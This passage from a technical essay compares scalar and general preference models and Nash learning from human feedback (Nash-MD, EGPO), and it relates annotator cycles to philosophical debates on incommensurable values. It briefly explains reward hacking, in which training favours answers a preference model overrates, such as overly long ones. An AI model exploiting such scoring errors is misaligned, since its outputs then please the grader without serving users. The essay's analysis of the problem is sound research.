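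The hybrid's results are better, but they depend on the preference model's size. Huang and colleagues trained a language model with SPPO, using each of the three kinds of preference model. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the hybrid had a clear lead, with a length-controlled win rate of 43.00 per cent after three rounds, compared with 40.25 for GPM and 40.08 for Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the hybrid was no better than Bradley–Terry, at 40.62 per cent compared with 40.56, while GPM reached 41.14.

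Huang and colleagues improved the hybrid's results by changing the weights of its two parts during training. In round $t$, they multiplied the transitive part by $1+1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic part by $1-1/\sqrt t$. The first round used only the transitive part, with a weight of 2. By the third round, the weights were 1.58 and 0.42. With the larger preference model, this schedule raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.62 to 41.90 per cent. The reverse schedule, which began with only the cyclic part, lowered it to 38.66 per cent.

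Huang and colleagues interpret this as a reason to learn general quality first and finer distinctions later. But the cyclic part never reached half its normal weight in their best schedule, so the result could equally mean that the scalar reward provided most of the useful signal.

### What flexibility costs

If people's preferences do fit a scalar reward, a more flexible model can be less accurate than a scalar one. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives an example in which annotators compare every pair of $K$ answers equally often and a true reward determines their choices. To estimate an answer's reward, a scalar reward model can use the votes on all $K-1$ pairs that include it, while a model that estimates each pair separately can use only the votes on that pair. The upper bound on the pairwise model's largest error is about $\sqrt K$ times as large, or about ten times as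 large for 100 answers.

These errors matter because training searches for answers that the preference model rates highly, including those it overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. The long answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may be an example. GPM should lose less accuracy than the model in this calculation, which treats every pair separately, because GPM represents each answer with a short vector and uses that vector in every comparison. The calculation doesn't show how much less.

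If people's preferences really are cyclic, collecting more votes will not fix the errors this causes in a scalar reward model, while a sufficiently flexible preference model can keep improving. The choice between a scalar reward and a general preference model therefore depends partly on how common and how strong cycles are in human judgments, which we cannot determine from existing preference datasets.

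### What a probability of one half leaves out

A general preference model can also represent some choices that result from incomparability. In the earlier example, people choose a corrected answer (A+) over the original (A) 90 per cent of the time, but split evenly between either one and B. No scalar reward can reproduce these frequencies, but a GPM with four numbers per answer can, by putting A and A+ in the first pair of numbers and B in the second. B's score against both is then zero, whatever the score between A+ and A.

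A general preference model still gives each pair of answers a single probability, and 0.5 can mean that everyone finds the two answers equally good, that the annotators are divided, or that nobody can rank the answers. Longer vectors do not distinguish these cases, because the model learns to predict the same votes in all three. If the split stays even after a small correction to one answer, that is evidence against the answers being equally good, but the annotators may still be divided, because those with strong preferences for A or B would not change their votes.

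GPM's vectors also don't show what causes a cycle in pooled votes. They would be the same whether the votes came from three groups with conflicting rankings or from people who each have cyclic preferences and sometimes make mistakes.

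## What does Nash learning aim at when no answer beats all others?

A general preference model can predict a cycle correctly, but a developer still won't know which answer to train towards. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three. If a language model always gives the same one of these answers, people will usually prefer a model that always gives one of the other two.

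Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) aims for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as an alternative to training on a reward.

### A game between two policies

Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to an answer from policy $\pi'$. NLHF looks for

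$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This describes a game between two players who each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is the win rate of $\pi$, and the second player's is one minus that. The inner minimum is the win rate of $\pi$ against its strongest opponent, and the outer maximum is the highest such win rate over all choices of $\pi$.

In the example, a policy that always gives A can guarantee a win rate of only one third, because the opponent can always give C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time guarantees one half. Against an opponent that always gives A, it wins half the time when it gives A, a third of the time when it gives B, and two thirds when it gives C, which averages to one half. The average is the same against B and C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

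John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that such a policy exists for any pattern of preferences among finitely many answers. If players may randomise and one player's gain is the other's loss, the highest win rate $v$ that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate to which the second can limit the first. Both players have the same options, so the second can also guarantee $v$, which limits the first to $1-v$. Hence $v=1-v$, and $v$ is one half. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

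The idea is older than NLHF. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2015 work on learning from comparisons, which called the equilibrium policy a von Neumann winner. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery.

### Three groups with one firm preference each

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can reflect a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, one group always prefers A to B, a second always prefers B to C, and a third always prefers C to A. Each group splits evenly on the other two pairs. The first group is slightly smaller or larger than the others, depending on the sign of a small number $\varepsilon$.

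| Group's firm preference | Group's share of people | Overall vote for that preference | Winning margin above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | $1/3-\varepsilon$ | $2/3-\varepsilon/2$ | $1/6-\varepsilon/2$ |
| B over C | $1/3+\varepsilon/2$ | $2/3+\varepsilon/4$ | $1/6+\varepsilon/4$ |
| C over A | $1/3+\varepsilon/2$ | $2/3+\varepsilon/4$ | $1/6+\varepsilon/4$ |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally many votes on each pair gives the highest reward to B when $\varepsilon$ is positive and to A when it is negative. A policy that maximises this reward without a KL penalty therefore always gives B while $\varepsilon$ is positive, but switches entirely to A once the first group becomes slightly larger than the others.

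To find the equilibrium, suppose it gives A, B and C with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$. Each answer must win exactly half the time against this mixture, since otherwise an opponent could gain by giving the strongest answer every time. A gains its margin over B whenever it meets B, and loses C's margin over A whenever it meets C. These must balance, so

$$q\left(\tfrac16-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)=r\left(\tfrac16+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\right).$$

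The conditions for B and C have the same form. Together they make each answer's probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The three margins add up to one half, so we double them to get probabilities:

$$p=\tfrac13+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\qquad q=\tfrac13+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\qquad r=\tfrac13-\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.03$, A and B each have a probability of 34.8 per cent at equilibrium, and C has 30.3 per cent. These probabilities change smoothly with the population, which Munos and colleagues consider an advantage over the reward model's sudden switch.

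The contrast is smaller with the KL penalty that RLHF normally uses. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, B's reward is only about 0.03 higher than C's and 0.06 higher than A's. If the reference policy gives all three equally often and $\beta$ is 1, RLHF gives B 34.3 per cent of the time, C 33.3 per cent and A 32.3 per cent. These shares also change smoothly with $\varepsilon$, whereas maximising a reward without a penalty produces the sudden switch.

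If more people join the group that prefers A to B, the equilibrium policy chooses A less often. As $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.03 to −0.03, A's share drops from 34.8 to 31.8 per cent, while C's rises from 30.3 to 36.3. B now loses to A more heavily, so C, which B beats, must appear more often for B to keep winning half the time. The policy therefore does not represent each group in proportion to its size, as a developer might expect it to.

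The groups themselves are unusual because no scalar reward fits even one group's choices. People in the first group prefer A to B but are evenly split between A and C and between B and C. Dana showed the same pattern with a corrected answer, the original and a blunt rival. Ana, Ben and Chloe would make a simpler example, since each has an ordinary ranking and their equilibrium also gives each answer a third of the time.

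### When the equilibrium is a single answer

If one answer beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. It must be a mixture in that case because a policy that always gives the same answer can only be an equilibrium if no other answer beats it. They also show that a mixture must contain at least three answers. If it contained only two, one would beat the other, and always giving the better one would beat the mixture.

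In the earlier example with five people and three colours, NLHF would therefore always pick blue, whereas a fitted reward model puts red first.

The equilibrium also handles cycles that don't involve the best answers. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside it. A method is Smith consistent if it only ever picks from this set. NLHF has this property when the preference model is correct. Suppose an equilibrium policy sometimes gave an answer from outside the set. We could build a rival that gives only the policy's answers from inside the set, in the same proportions. The rival would draw with the inside answers on average and beat the outside ones, so it would win more than half the time overall, which is impossible against an equilibrium. (If the policy gave only outside answers, any member of the set would beat it.)

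In the last section's example, D beats A, B and C, which form a cycle. The Smith set is just D, so NLHF always gives D. This guarantee can fail when the votes are close. If D truly beats A with 51 per cent of the votes but the preference model estimates 49 per cent, D is not a Condorcet winner in the game the developer solves. Liu and colleagues mention follow-up work by Shi and colleagues on Condorcet and Smith consistency when the estimated preferences are noisy.

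Duplicates don't distort the equilibrium either. If we add a copy of C to the symmetric cycle, A and B each keep a third of the probability, and C and its copy share the remaining third. By contrast, the average scores in the last section ranked B first after the same change.

Liu and colleagues argue that mixtures will be common, so NLHF will tend to preserve minority preferences. They use the random-ranking models described earlier and hold the number of annotators fixed while the number of answers $n$ grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls like $n^{-1/2}$ with three annotators, $n^{-2/3}$ with five, and close to $n^{-1}$ with a large odd number. With three annotators, a hundred times as many answers make a Condorcet winner roughly ten times less likely. This holds even when one answer is much better than the rest, as long as the weights stay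 within fixed bounds.

But these mixtures add variety without preserving minority views. Like the cycles in the other theorem, they come from asking a small panel. If one answer has a higher weight than all the others, it is the whole population's Condorcet winner, and the population's equilibrium always returns that answer.

Without a KL penalty, NLHF always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one, even if a large minority prefers another answer. If 51 per cent of people prefer a brief answer and 49 per cent a thorough one, it always gives the brief answer. Liu and colleagues' contrast between NLHF and RLHF also concerns the case where the KL penalty shrinks to zero. With a penalty, either method can give a mix of answers.

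### How Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium

Self-play, which trains a policy against its own current version, does not reliably find the equilibrium. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a policy that mostly gives A learns to give more C, then more B, then more A again, and may keep circling. Under standard methods, the average of all its past versions approaches the equilibrium, but to use that average, a developer would have to store and run every version of a large language model.

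Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method that here multiplies each answer's probability by a factor instead of adding to it.

They first add a KL penalty to the game, so that each player pays for moving away from the reference policy:

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

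The penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes the equilibrium unique, but it also changes which policy Nash learning aims at. A policy far from the reference may beat the new equilibrium when the two are compared without the penalty, as long as its lead is too small to offset the penalty.

Each step of Nash-MD begins by blending the current policy $\pi_t$ with the reference policy:

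$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The algorithm then works out how often each answer $y$ would beat an answer from this blend, and raises the probability of the answers that win more often:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

This example uses the symmetric cycle again, with a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often, $\eta=1$ and $\tau=0.1$. The current policy gives A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Blending it with the reference policy changes these to 57.6, 30.9 and 11.5 per cent. Against the blend, A wins 53.2 per cent of the time, B 42.3 and C 54.5. After the update, the policy gives A 59.4 per cent of the time, B 28.6 and C 12.0. C gains because it beats A, the most common answer.

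Ordinary mirror descent also starts from the blend, but it measures win rates against the current policy. Nash-MD measures them against the blend itself, and this small change is what lets Munos and colleagues prove their guarantee. At each step, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$, and then grows by at most $2\eta^2$. If the step size falls at the right rate, the shrinking dominates, and after $T$ steps

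$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after 8,000 steps. Halving the penalty quadruples the number of steps.

The proof covers a policy that stores a separate probability for every answer. A language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Munos and colleagues blend the two policies' probabilities for each token. This differs from blending the probabilities of whole answers, and they leave the difference for future work. They also take a single gradient step where the theory requires solving each update fully.

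### The original summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons, then used it to train a smaller language model. A separate setting controlled how much of the reference policy was mixed into the opponent. They compared the results using Google's language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge, because asking people would have been harder.

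| Opponent during training | Weight of the reference policy | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 0 | 48.9% |
| Mostly the current policy | 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Even blend | 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mostly the reference policy | 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Reference policy only | 1 | 14.8% |

Each rate has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points. A policy trained only against the reference beat it but did badly against the other opponents. The best version of Nash-MD beat every other model in the comparison.

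Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was meant to show that NLHF could work with a language model, not that one method is superior. RLHF used a reward model and NLHF used a preference model, so differences between those models could affect the result, and a proper comparison would need a larger study.

### Self-play and later algorithms

Later researchers have mostly tried to reach the equilibrium faster or more reliably. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) compare the guarantees of several such algorithms in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. One is self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the 2024 training method behind many of the last section's results. Its guarantee applies only to the average of all past policies. Without a KL penalty, SPPO needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium.

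Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, EGPO, first makes a provisional update against the current policy. It then returns to the current policy and makes the real update against the provisional one. This damps the circling because the real update accounts for the opponent's expected change. With exact updates, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and the final policy reaches an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the original game in a number of steps proportional to only $1/\epsilon$. With noisy updates, the policy converges at the same rate but stops some distance from the equilibrium.

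EGPO's guarantee requires a step size that shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, so its guaranteed convergence is not always faster than Nash-MD's. Suppose $\tau=0.1$ and both algorithms start from a reference policy that gives every answer equally often. With 100 possible answers, EGPO's bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 7,700 steps, close to Nash-MD's 8,000. With 10,000 answers, EGPO's figure rises to about 900,000, while Nash-MD's stays at 8,000. A prompt has far more possible answers than that, so the theory gives little reason to expect EGPO to be faster on a language model.

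EGPO did better than Nash-MD in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which used prompts about safety. EGPO's best version beat the reference policy 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 72.9 per cent for Nash-MD. In direct comparisons, it beat Nash-MD between 53 and 56 per cent of the time. The judge was a 2-billion-parameter language model that Zhou and colleagues had trained on public preference datasets. They call its choices the "ground truth" because the algorithms were optimised for this model's choices rather than people's.

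EGPO's theory also assumes that training can sample all answers equally often. For a language model, nearly all of those answers would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues approximate this by making the current policy sample more randomly.

Tiapkin and colleagues instead analyse policies with shared parameters, as in a neural network. They find that plain self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough, but may be unstable otherwise. Their method, Nash Prox, therefore keeps the policy close to both the reference policy, which limits how far it drifts overall, and a slowly updated copy of itself, which limits how far it moves at once. They prove that the underlying algorithm converges without requiring a strong penalty, under certain assumptions about the network, and describe Nash Prox's results on language models as competitive.

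Other researchers have changed the game itself. Tiapkin and colleagues cite versions for multi-turn conversations and versions in which one player moves first. Multiplayer versions train each policy against several opponents instead of one.

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their method, Diff.-NPO, combines the reference policy and the previous policy much as the language-model algorithms do. They compared it with an online version of direct preference optimisation on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. On one set of test prompts, Diff.-NPO beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78.5 per cent of comparisons, against 74.8 per cent for direct preference optimisation. The figures for SDXL were 77.7 and 74.2 per cent. These are averages over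 five automatic scoring models, not human judgments.

### Do the gains come from intransitive preferences?

None of these experiments traces an improvement to cycles in human judgments, although the possibility of cycles is a main argument for the method.

The image experiment rules this explanation out. For each prompt, Hu and colleagues generated eight images, ranked them with the same five scoring models, and trained on the images with the best and worst average ranks. An average rank is a single number per image, so the training preferences could not contain a cycle. The improvement probably came from how the algorithm uses the previous policy. When they removed that policy from the training objective, which makes the objective equivalent to direct preference optimisation, the average score from one of the scoring models fell from 0.89 to 0.69.

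In the summarisation experiment, the preference model matched people's choices on about 78 per cent of test pairs, compared with 76 per cent for the reward model. A scalar reward could match all of those choices unless they formed a cycle, and Munos and colleagues do not report one. PaLM 2's comparisons of the trained policies did form a cycle. RLHF beat self-play 51.1 per cent of the time, self-play beat a version with averaged parameters 51.2 per cent of the time, and that version beat RLHF 51.0 per cent of the time. All three results are within the margin of error of an even split.

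Zhou and colleagues call their judge non-transitive because the algorithm MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly. These results don't form a cycle, since both algorithms beat the reference policy. The full table of win rates puts all the algorithms in a consistent order, with EGPO first.

A cycle between policies would not show that preferences between answers are cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example based on intransitive dice. Nine answers have scores from 1 to 9, and people always prefer the higher score. One policy picks at random from answers 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. Yet a scalar reward describes these preferences perfectly, and the equilibrium is to give answer 9 every time.

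To test whether cycles matter, researchers would have to train twice with the same algorithm, once on a general preference model and once on a scalar reward model. The SPPO experiments in the last section made this comparison and, after correcting for length, showed no consistent advantage for the general model. But nobody had established that the training data contained human cycles. A better test would start with answers that repeated votes had shown to form a cycle, and would ask people to judge the results.

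### Is an unbeatable policy what people want?

There is a good case for randomising between answers when people's rankings conflict. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all receive answer A, Ana gets her first choice, Chloe her second and Ben his last. Whichever answer the developer picks, one person gets their least favourite. The equilibrium gives each person their first, second and third choices equally often. Language models already generate text partly at random, so the policy needs no new mechanism.

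However, if the developer can find out that Ana is asking, it would be better to give her A every time. A lottery is fair only while the model can't tell people apart. It is also a strange way to give advice, because a patient who asks twice whether to stop taking a medicine could get opposite answers, even from a policy that no other policy beats. If one person's own preferences are cyclic, the lottery doesn't satisfy her either, because she would prefer another answer to whichever one she gets.

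A second objection is that the answer that wins comparisons can satisfy people less on average. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, 60 per cent of people value answer X at 0.6 and answer Y at 0.5, while the other 40 per cent value X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, X wins and NLHF always gives it, even though its average value is 0.36 and Y's is 0.70.

A method's distortion is the worst possible ratio between the best achievable average and the average the method achieves. In this example the ratio is 1.9. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. They prove that NLHF has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from such comparisons, while RLHF's is at least about twice as high. So although NLHF can favour the wrong answer, this is partly a limit of pairwise votes,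 which also affects RLHF.

Their limit is higher when each person chooses more consistently, because the noise in people's choices carries information about how strongly they feel. If a difference of 0.1 in value gave log-odds of only 0.5, and a difference of 1 gave log-odds of 5, the 60 per cent who slightly prefer X would often vote for Y. X would then get only 38 per cent of the votes, and NLHF would choose Y.

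Win rate and average reward can rank two policies differently even when everyone shares one reward function. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose rewards are 2.20, 0.69 and 0. One policy always gives the middle answer. Another gives the best answer a third of the time and the worst two thirds of the time. The second has the higher average reward, 0.73, but people prefer the first policy's answer 50.5 per cent of the time. A win rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so a very large advantage in some comparisons counts for less than it does in an average reward. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the gaps between rewards measure how much people benefit, and gaps between Bradley–Terry rewards only measure how consistently people choose one answer over another.

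NLHF deals better with some incomparable answers. Suppose people prefer a corrected answer A+ to the original A, but split evenly when comparing either version with B. Then any mixture of A+ and B is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium includes A. Dana's two utilities produced the same set of acceptable answers. The game doesn't favor any particular mixture of A+ and B unless a penalty is added, which lets the reference policy influence how often the model gives each.

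But the equilibrium depends only on the choice frequencies, so it is the same whatever causes a cycle. Suppose a developer collects one vote on each pair of three answers and treats each vote as the true choice frequency. If the votes form a cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. The votes could have come from Ana, Ben and Chloe, who will never agree, or from judges who share rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and produced a cycle by chance, which happens about one time in eight. With more votes, the cycle would remain in the first case but disappear in the second. Until the developer collects them, the policy gives the judges who share rewards the worst answer as often as the best.

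## Do cycles and hesitation show incommensurable values or only noise?

The same votes can come from people who disagree, people who make mistakes, or people who cannot rank the answers at all. Critics of scalar rewards often favour the last explanation. They argue that people hesitate, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the values at stake have no common measure, so no single number could represent an answer's worth. This argument works only if incomparability explains the choices better than disagreement or mistakes do, and if we can infer something about the values themselves from how people choose.

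### What each explanation predicts

Hesitation and cycles in annotators' judgments can have several causes. An annotator may have one stable ranking but sometimes misreport it through random error. The judgments may also mix several transitive rankings, held by one person at different times or by different people. An annotator's attention may shift, so that they judge one pair of answers by clarity and another by accuracy. They may lack a relevant fact, or "better" may be vague, with no sharp boundary. Finally, they may know everything relevant and still find the answers incomparable or on a par.

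The table assumes that people who cannot rank two answers pick one by tossing a fair coin. Abstaining costs them a small fee.

| | Random error | Changing or pooled rankings | Shifting attention | Ignorance or vagueness | Incomparability or parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | Answers vary on close pairs | Answers vary if one person's ranking changes, but not if people have fixed rankings | Same answer | Answers vary | Answers vary |
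| Strength and direction of cycles | Chance cycles that disappear with more votes | Can persist in one direction, but only weakly | Can persist in one direction and be strong | Weak, from forced guesses | Weak, from forced picks |
| Response time | Slow on close pairs | Slow when the current ranking is close | Fast if one attribute decides | Slow | Slow |
| Small improvement to A | More people choose A | May change few votes | Matters only if people attend to it | May not settle the choice | Does not settle the choice |
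| Paid option to abstain | No reason to pay | Worth paying only to keep options open | No reason to pay | Worth paying if facts may arrive | May be worth paying to postpone or avoid choosing |
| Further deliberation | Choices approach one ranking | One person may settle, but a group may stay divided | Cycle may disappear once people compare every attribute | Facts cure ignorance but not vagueness | No winner, unless the person commits to one |

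These predictions follow from the definitions. No study seems to have run all six tests on the same people.

Strong cycles count against incomparability. If people toss a coin whenever they cannot rank two answers, their choice frequencies around a cycle add up to at most 2, which is also the limit for a mixture of transitive rankings. Shifting attention has no such limit, so someone could make all three choices in a cycle nearly every time. The most striking cycles may look like the best evidence against a common scale, but they point to how people compare answers. (Someone who always picks the first answer shown can also exceed the limit, but reversing the order would expose the habit.)

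Slightly improving one response distinguishes incomparability from random error, but not from disagreement between annotators. Asking the same annotators again can distinguish incomparability from fixed disagreement, because annotators with firm opinions don't change their choices. It is harder to distinguish an annotator whose ranking keeps changing from one who cannot rank the responses, since both make different choices on different days.

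People who lack relevant facts about two options behave much as they would if the options were incomparable, until they learn those facts. Choice experiments cannot distinguish vagueness from incomparability even then, because both predict the same behaviour. They differ over whether "A is better than B" is false or neither true nor false.

### What philosophers claim about values

The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980): life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He argues that they are equally fundamental and share no underlying quantity, so adding them up would be like adding the size of a page to the mass of a book. Germain Grisez, whose theory Finnis developed, linked this claim to free choice. If one option offered all the good of another and more, nobody would have a reason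 to want the lesser option, so there would be no choice to make. Both were arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. They thought reason could still guide choices between conflicting goods, because moral principles can rule out an option.

Joseph Raz focuses more on options than on abstract goods. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is the usual definition of incomparability. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang objects to using "incommensurable" both for this and for the lack of a common unit.

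Chang thinks that the options in many hard choices are comparable. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) defines a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good overall. She explains these choices by parity, which she describes by asking two questions about the difference in value between the options.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
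|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

A scalar reward has no room for parity so defined. If the difference between two real numbers favours neither of them, it is zero.

Chang's main example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You may find that neither tastes better, and that adding cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it better than the sorbet. She argues that ignorance cannot explain this, because you are the authority on your own present taste. If the cream makes too little difference for you to judge reliably, she recommends adding more. Adding more is a sensible way to rule out small errors of judgment, but being the authority on your taste does not make every report of it accurate. The retests described earlier suggest that people's reports of their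 preferences are often unstable.

Chang argues against incomparability on the ground that people can make hard choices rationally. Someone choosing between two careers may deliberate and conclude that there is most reason to take one of them. Chang argues that reason could not support that conclusion if the careers were incomparable. Raz's answer, as she reports it, is that the reasons for eating a pear and a banana do not rank them, but wanting the pear can still make it rational to choose the pear. Chang replies that Raz counts the want twice if it was already among the considerations, and changes the question if it was not. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks a choice is rational as long as the alternative isn't better.

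Suppose we keep answer B fixed and improve answer A in tiny steps, from clearly worse than B to clearly better. In between is a zone where neither seems better. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome argues that it is indeterminate which answer is better in this zone, not that the two are incomparable. He assumes that the zone has no sharp edges, because "better" is a vague word. If the answers were incomparable, then near the upper edge it would be false that B is better, but not quite false that A is better. Broome holds that if one claim is false and the opposite claim is not, the opposite claim must be true. A would then already be better, so the edge would be sharp, which contradicts his assumption.

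Critics reject the step from "not false" to "true". Chang also objects that if vagueness fully explained hard choices, we could settle them by arbitrarily choosing a more precise meaning of "better". She thinks this misses what makes choosing a career hard. Her objection seems less of a problem for most annotation, where nobody would worry about tossing a coin between two birthday poems.

### Why a considered cycle would not support these views

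None of these philosophers' accounts predicts that an informed, careful person will judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Chang says that "better than" is transitive and "on a par" is not. Pie with cream may be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet on a par with plain pie, even though pie with cream is better than plain pie. These judgments don't form a cycle, because in two of the three comparisons neither option is better. Raz's incomparable options have the same structure.

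Neither Broome nor Finnis and Grisez predict cycles in considered judgments. Broome treats transitivity as part of the logic of "better". The word may have several acceptable precise meanings, but each of them puts the options in order. For Finnis and Grisez, choosing knowledge over play on one occasion does not involve measuring the two and finding knowledge greater, so three such choices in a circle would not be conflicting measurements.

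A cycle can therefore support these views only indirectly, when people had to choose between options they could not rank, and even then it is weak evidence. Someone like Dana, who cannot rank B against A or A+, produces a cycle in a quarter of triples when forced to choose. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produces one in about an eighth of triples. If those were the only two possibilities, observing one cycle would double the odds of incomparability.

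Some philosophers accept cycles in considered judgment. Larry Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that "better than" may not be transitive, because the factors that matter in comparing A with B may differ from those that matter in comparing A with C. This resembles the shifting attention in the table, but Temkin thinks the shift can be justified. A cycle that persisted after people saw all three comparisons together would support his view more than Raz's or Chang's. It would also be stronger evidence against scalar rewards than hesitation is, because no ordering could match all three judgments.

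### From judgments to values

People can make inconsistent judgments even when the things they compare share a perfect common scale. Suppose a porter lifts two 20-kilogram suitcases, A and B, and says which is heavier. His errors in judging the difference follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, so he picks each suitcase half the time. He then watches someone put a half-kilogram book into A. He is certain that A is heavier than before, but he picks it over B only about 60 per cent of the time.

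As with the corrected answer in earlier examples, no scalar reward with a fixed link function reproduces these choices. Yet the porter is comparing weights, which lie on a single scale, and just cannot judge them accurately. An annotator may be in the same position when two answers differ in how many errors they contain. Seeing one error corrected shows that the answer has improved, but not that it now has fewer errors than the other answer.

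People can judge consistently even when their values have no common measure. Finnis allows that a scholar may reasonably give knowledge priority over other goods in her own life without claiming that it is objectively greater. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. Groups can settle priorities too. *Law-Making and Incommensurability* (Mather, 2002) lists social traditions, prudential principles and intuition among the ways lawmakers can resolve conflicts between incommensurable goods.

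Annotation guidelines can also make choices orderly. If a guideline requires annotators to put safety before helpfulness in every conflict, their choices may be perfectly orderly because they are following that rule. This order would not show that safety and helpfulness share a scale.

Even if the Bradley–Terry model fit people's choices perfectly, its rewards would not measure value in a common unit. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 99 per cent prefer safe medical advice to advice that could kill. The model assigns both pairs a reward gap of 4.6, although the dangerous advice matters far more than the spelling mistake.

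Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a model of how people get from values to choices. People first evaluate the options by several standards, such as honesty and helpfulness. They then try to combine these evaluations into an overall ranking, which may be incomplete, and finally they decide what to do. Inconsistent choices could come from any of these steps, but the recorded vote shows only the final decision. An annotator might misjudge how helpful an answer is, find no acceptable way to weigh helpfulness against honesty, or pick at random because the interface requires a choice.

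The wording of the question also matters. Chang argues that things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. Apples and oranges, for example, are easy to compare as protection against scurvy. If an interface asks only which answer is "better", annotators have to choose the respect themselves. One may judge usefulness to a beginner and another completeness, or the same person may switch between them. A more precise question might remove the resulting cycles, which would suggest that they came from the ambiguous wording rather than from a conflict of values.

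Hesitation would be better evidence of incomparability if the annotator knew the facts, understood in what respect to compare the answers, and still could not rank them after deliberating and after one answer was slightly improved. Even then, philosophers would dispute whether this considered judgment about values was correct.

### How often do annotators face a conflict of basic goods?

Many comparisons do not involve a conflict between Finnis's basic goods. For example, two explanations of why the sky is blue may differ in accuracy, clarity and length, but both serve knowledge. An annotator may struggle to weigh these qualities, but they are mostly means to that end.

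Conflicts between basic goods are more likely when a user asks for dangerous information, or when honesty about a bad diagnosis would hurt someone who wants comfort. Nobody seems to have counted how often such conflicts occur in preference datasets. To count them, researchers would have to label the values at stake in a sample of comparisons and check whether different people assigned the same labels. They could then test whether annotators were less consistent when these goods conflicted than when two answers were merely similar in quality.

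The choice may be easy even where basic goods conflict. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to poison a reservoir withholds knowledge to protect life, and hardly anyone would find the comparison difficult. Chang points out that two values may be incomparable in the abstract while many particular instances of them are comparable.

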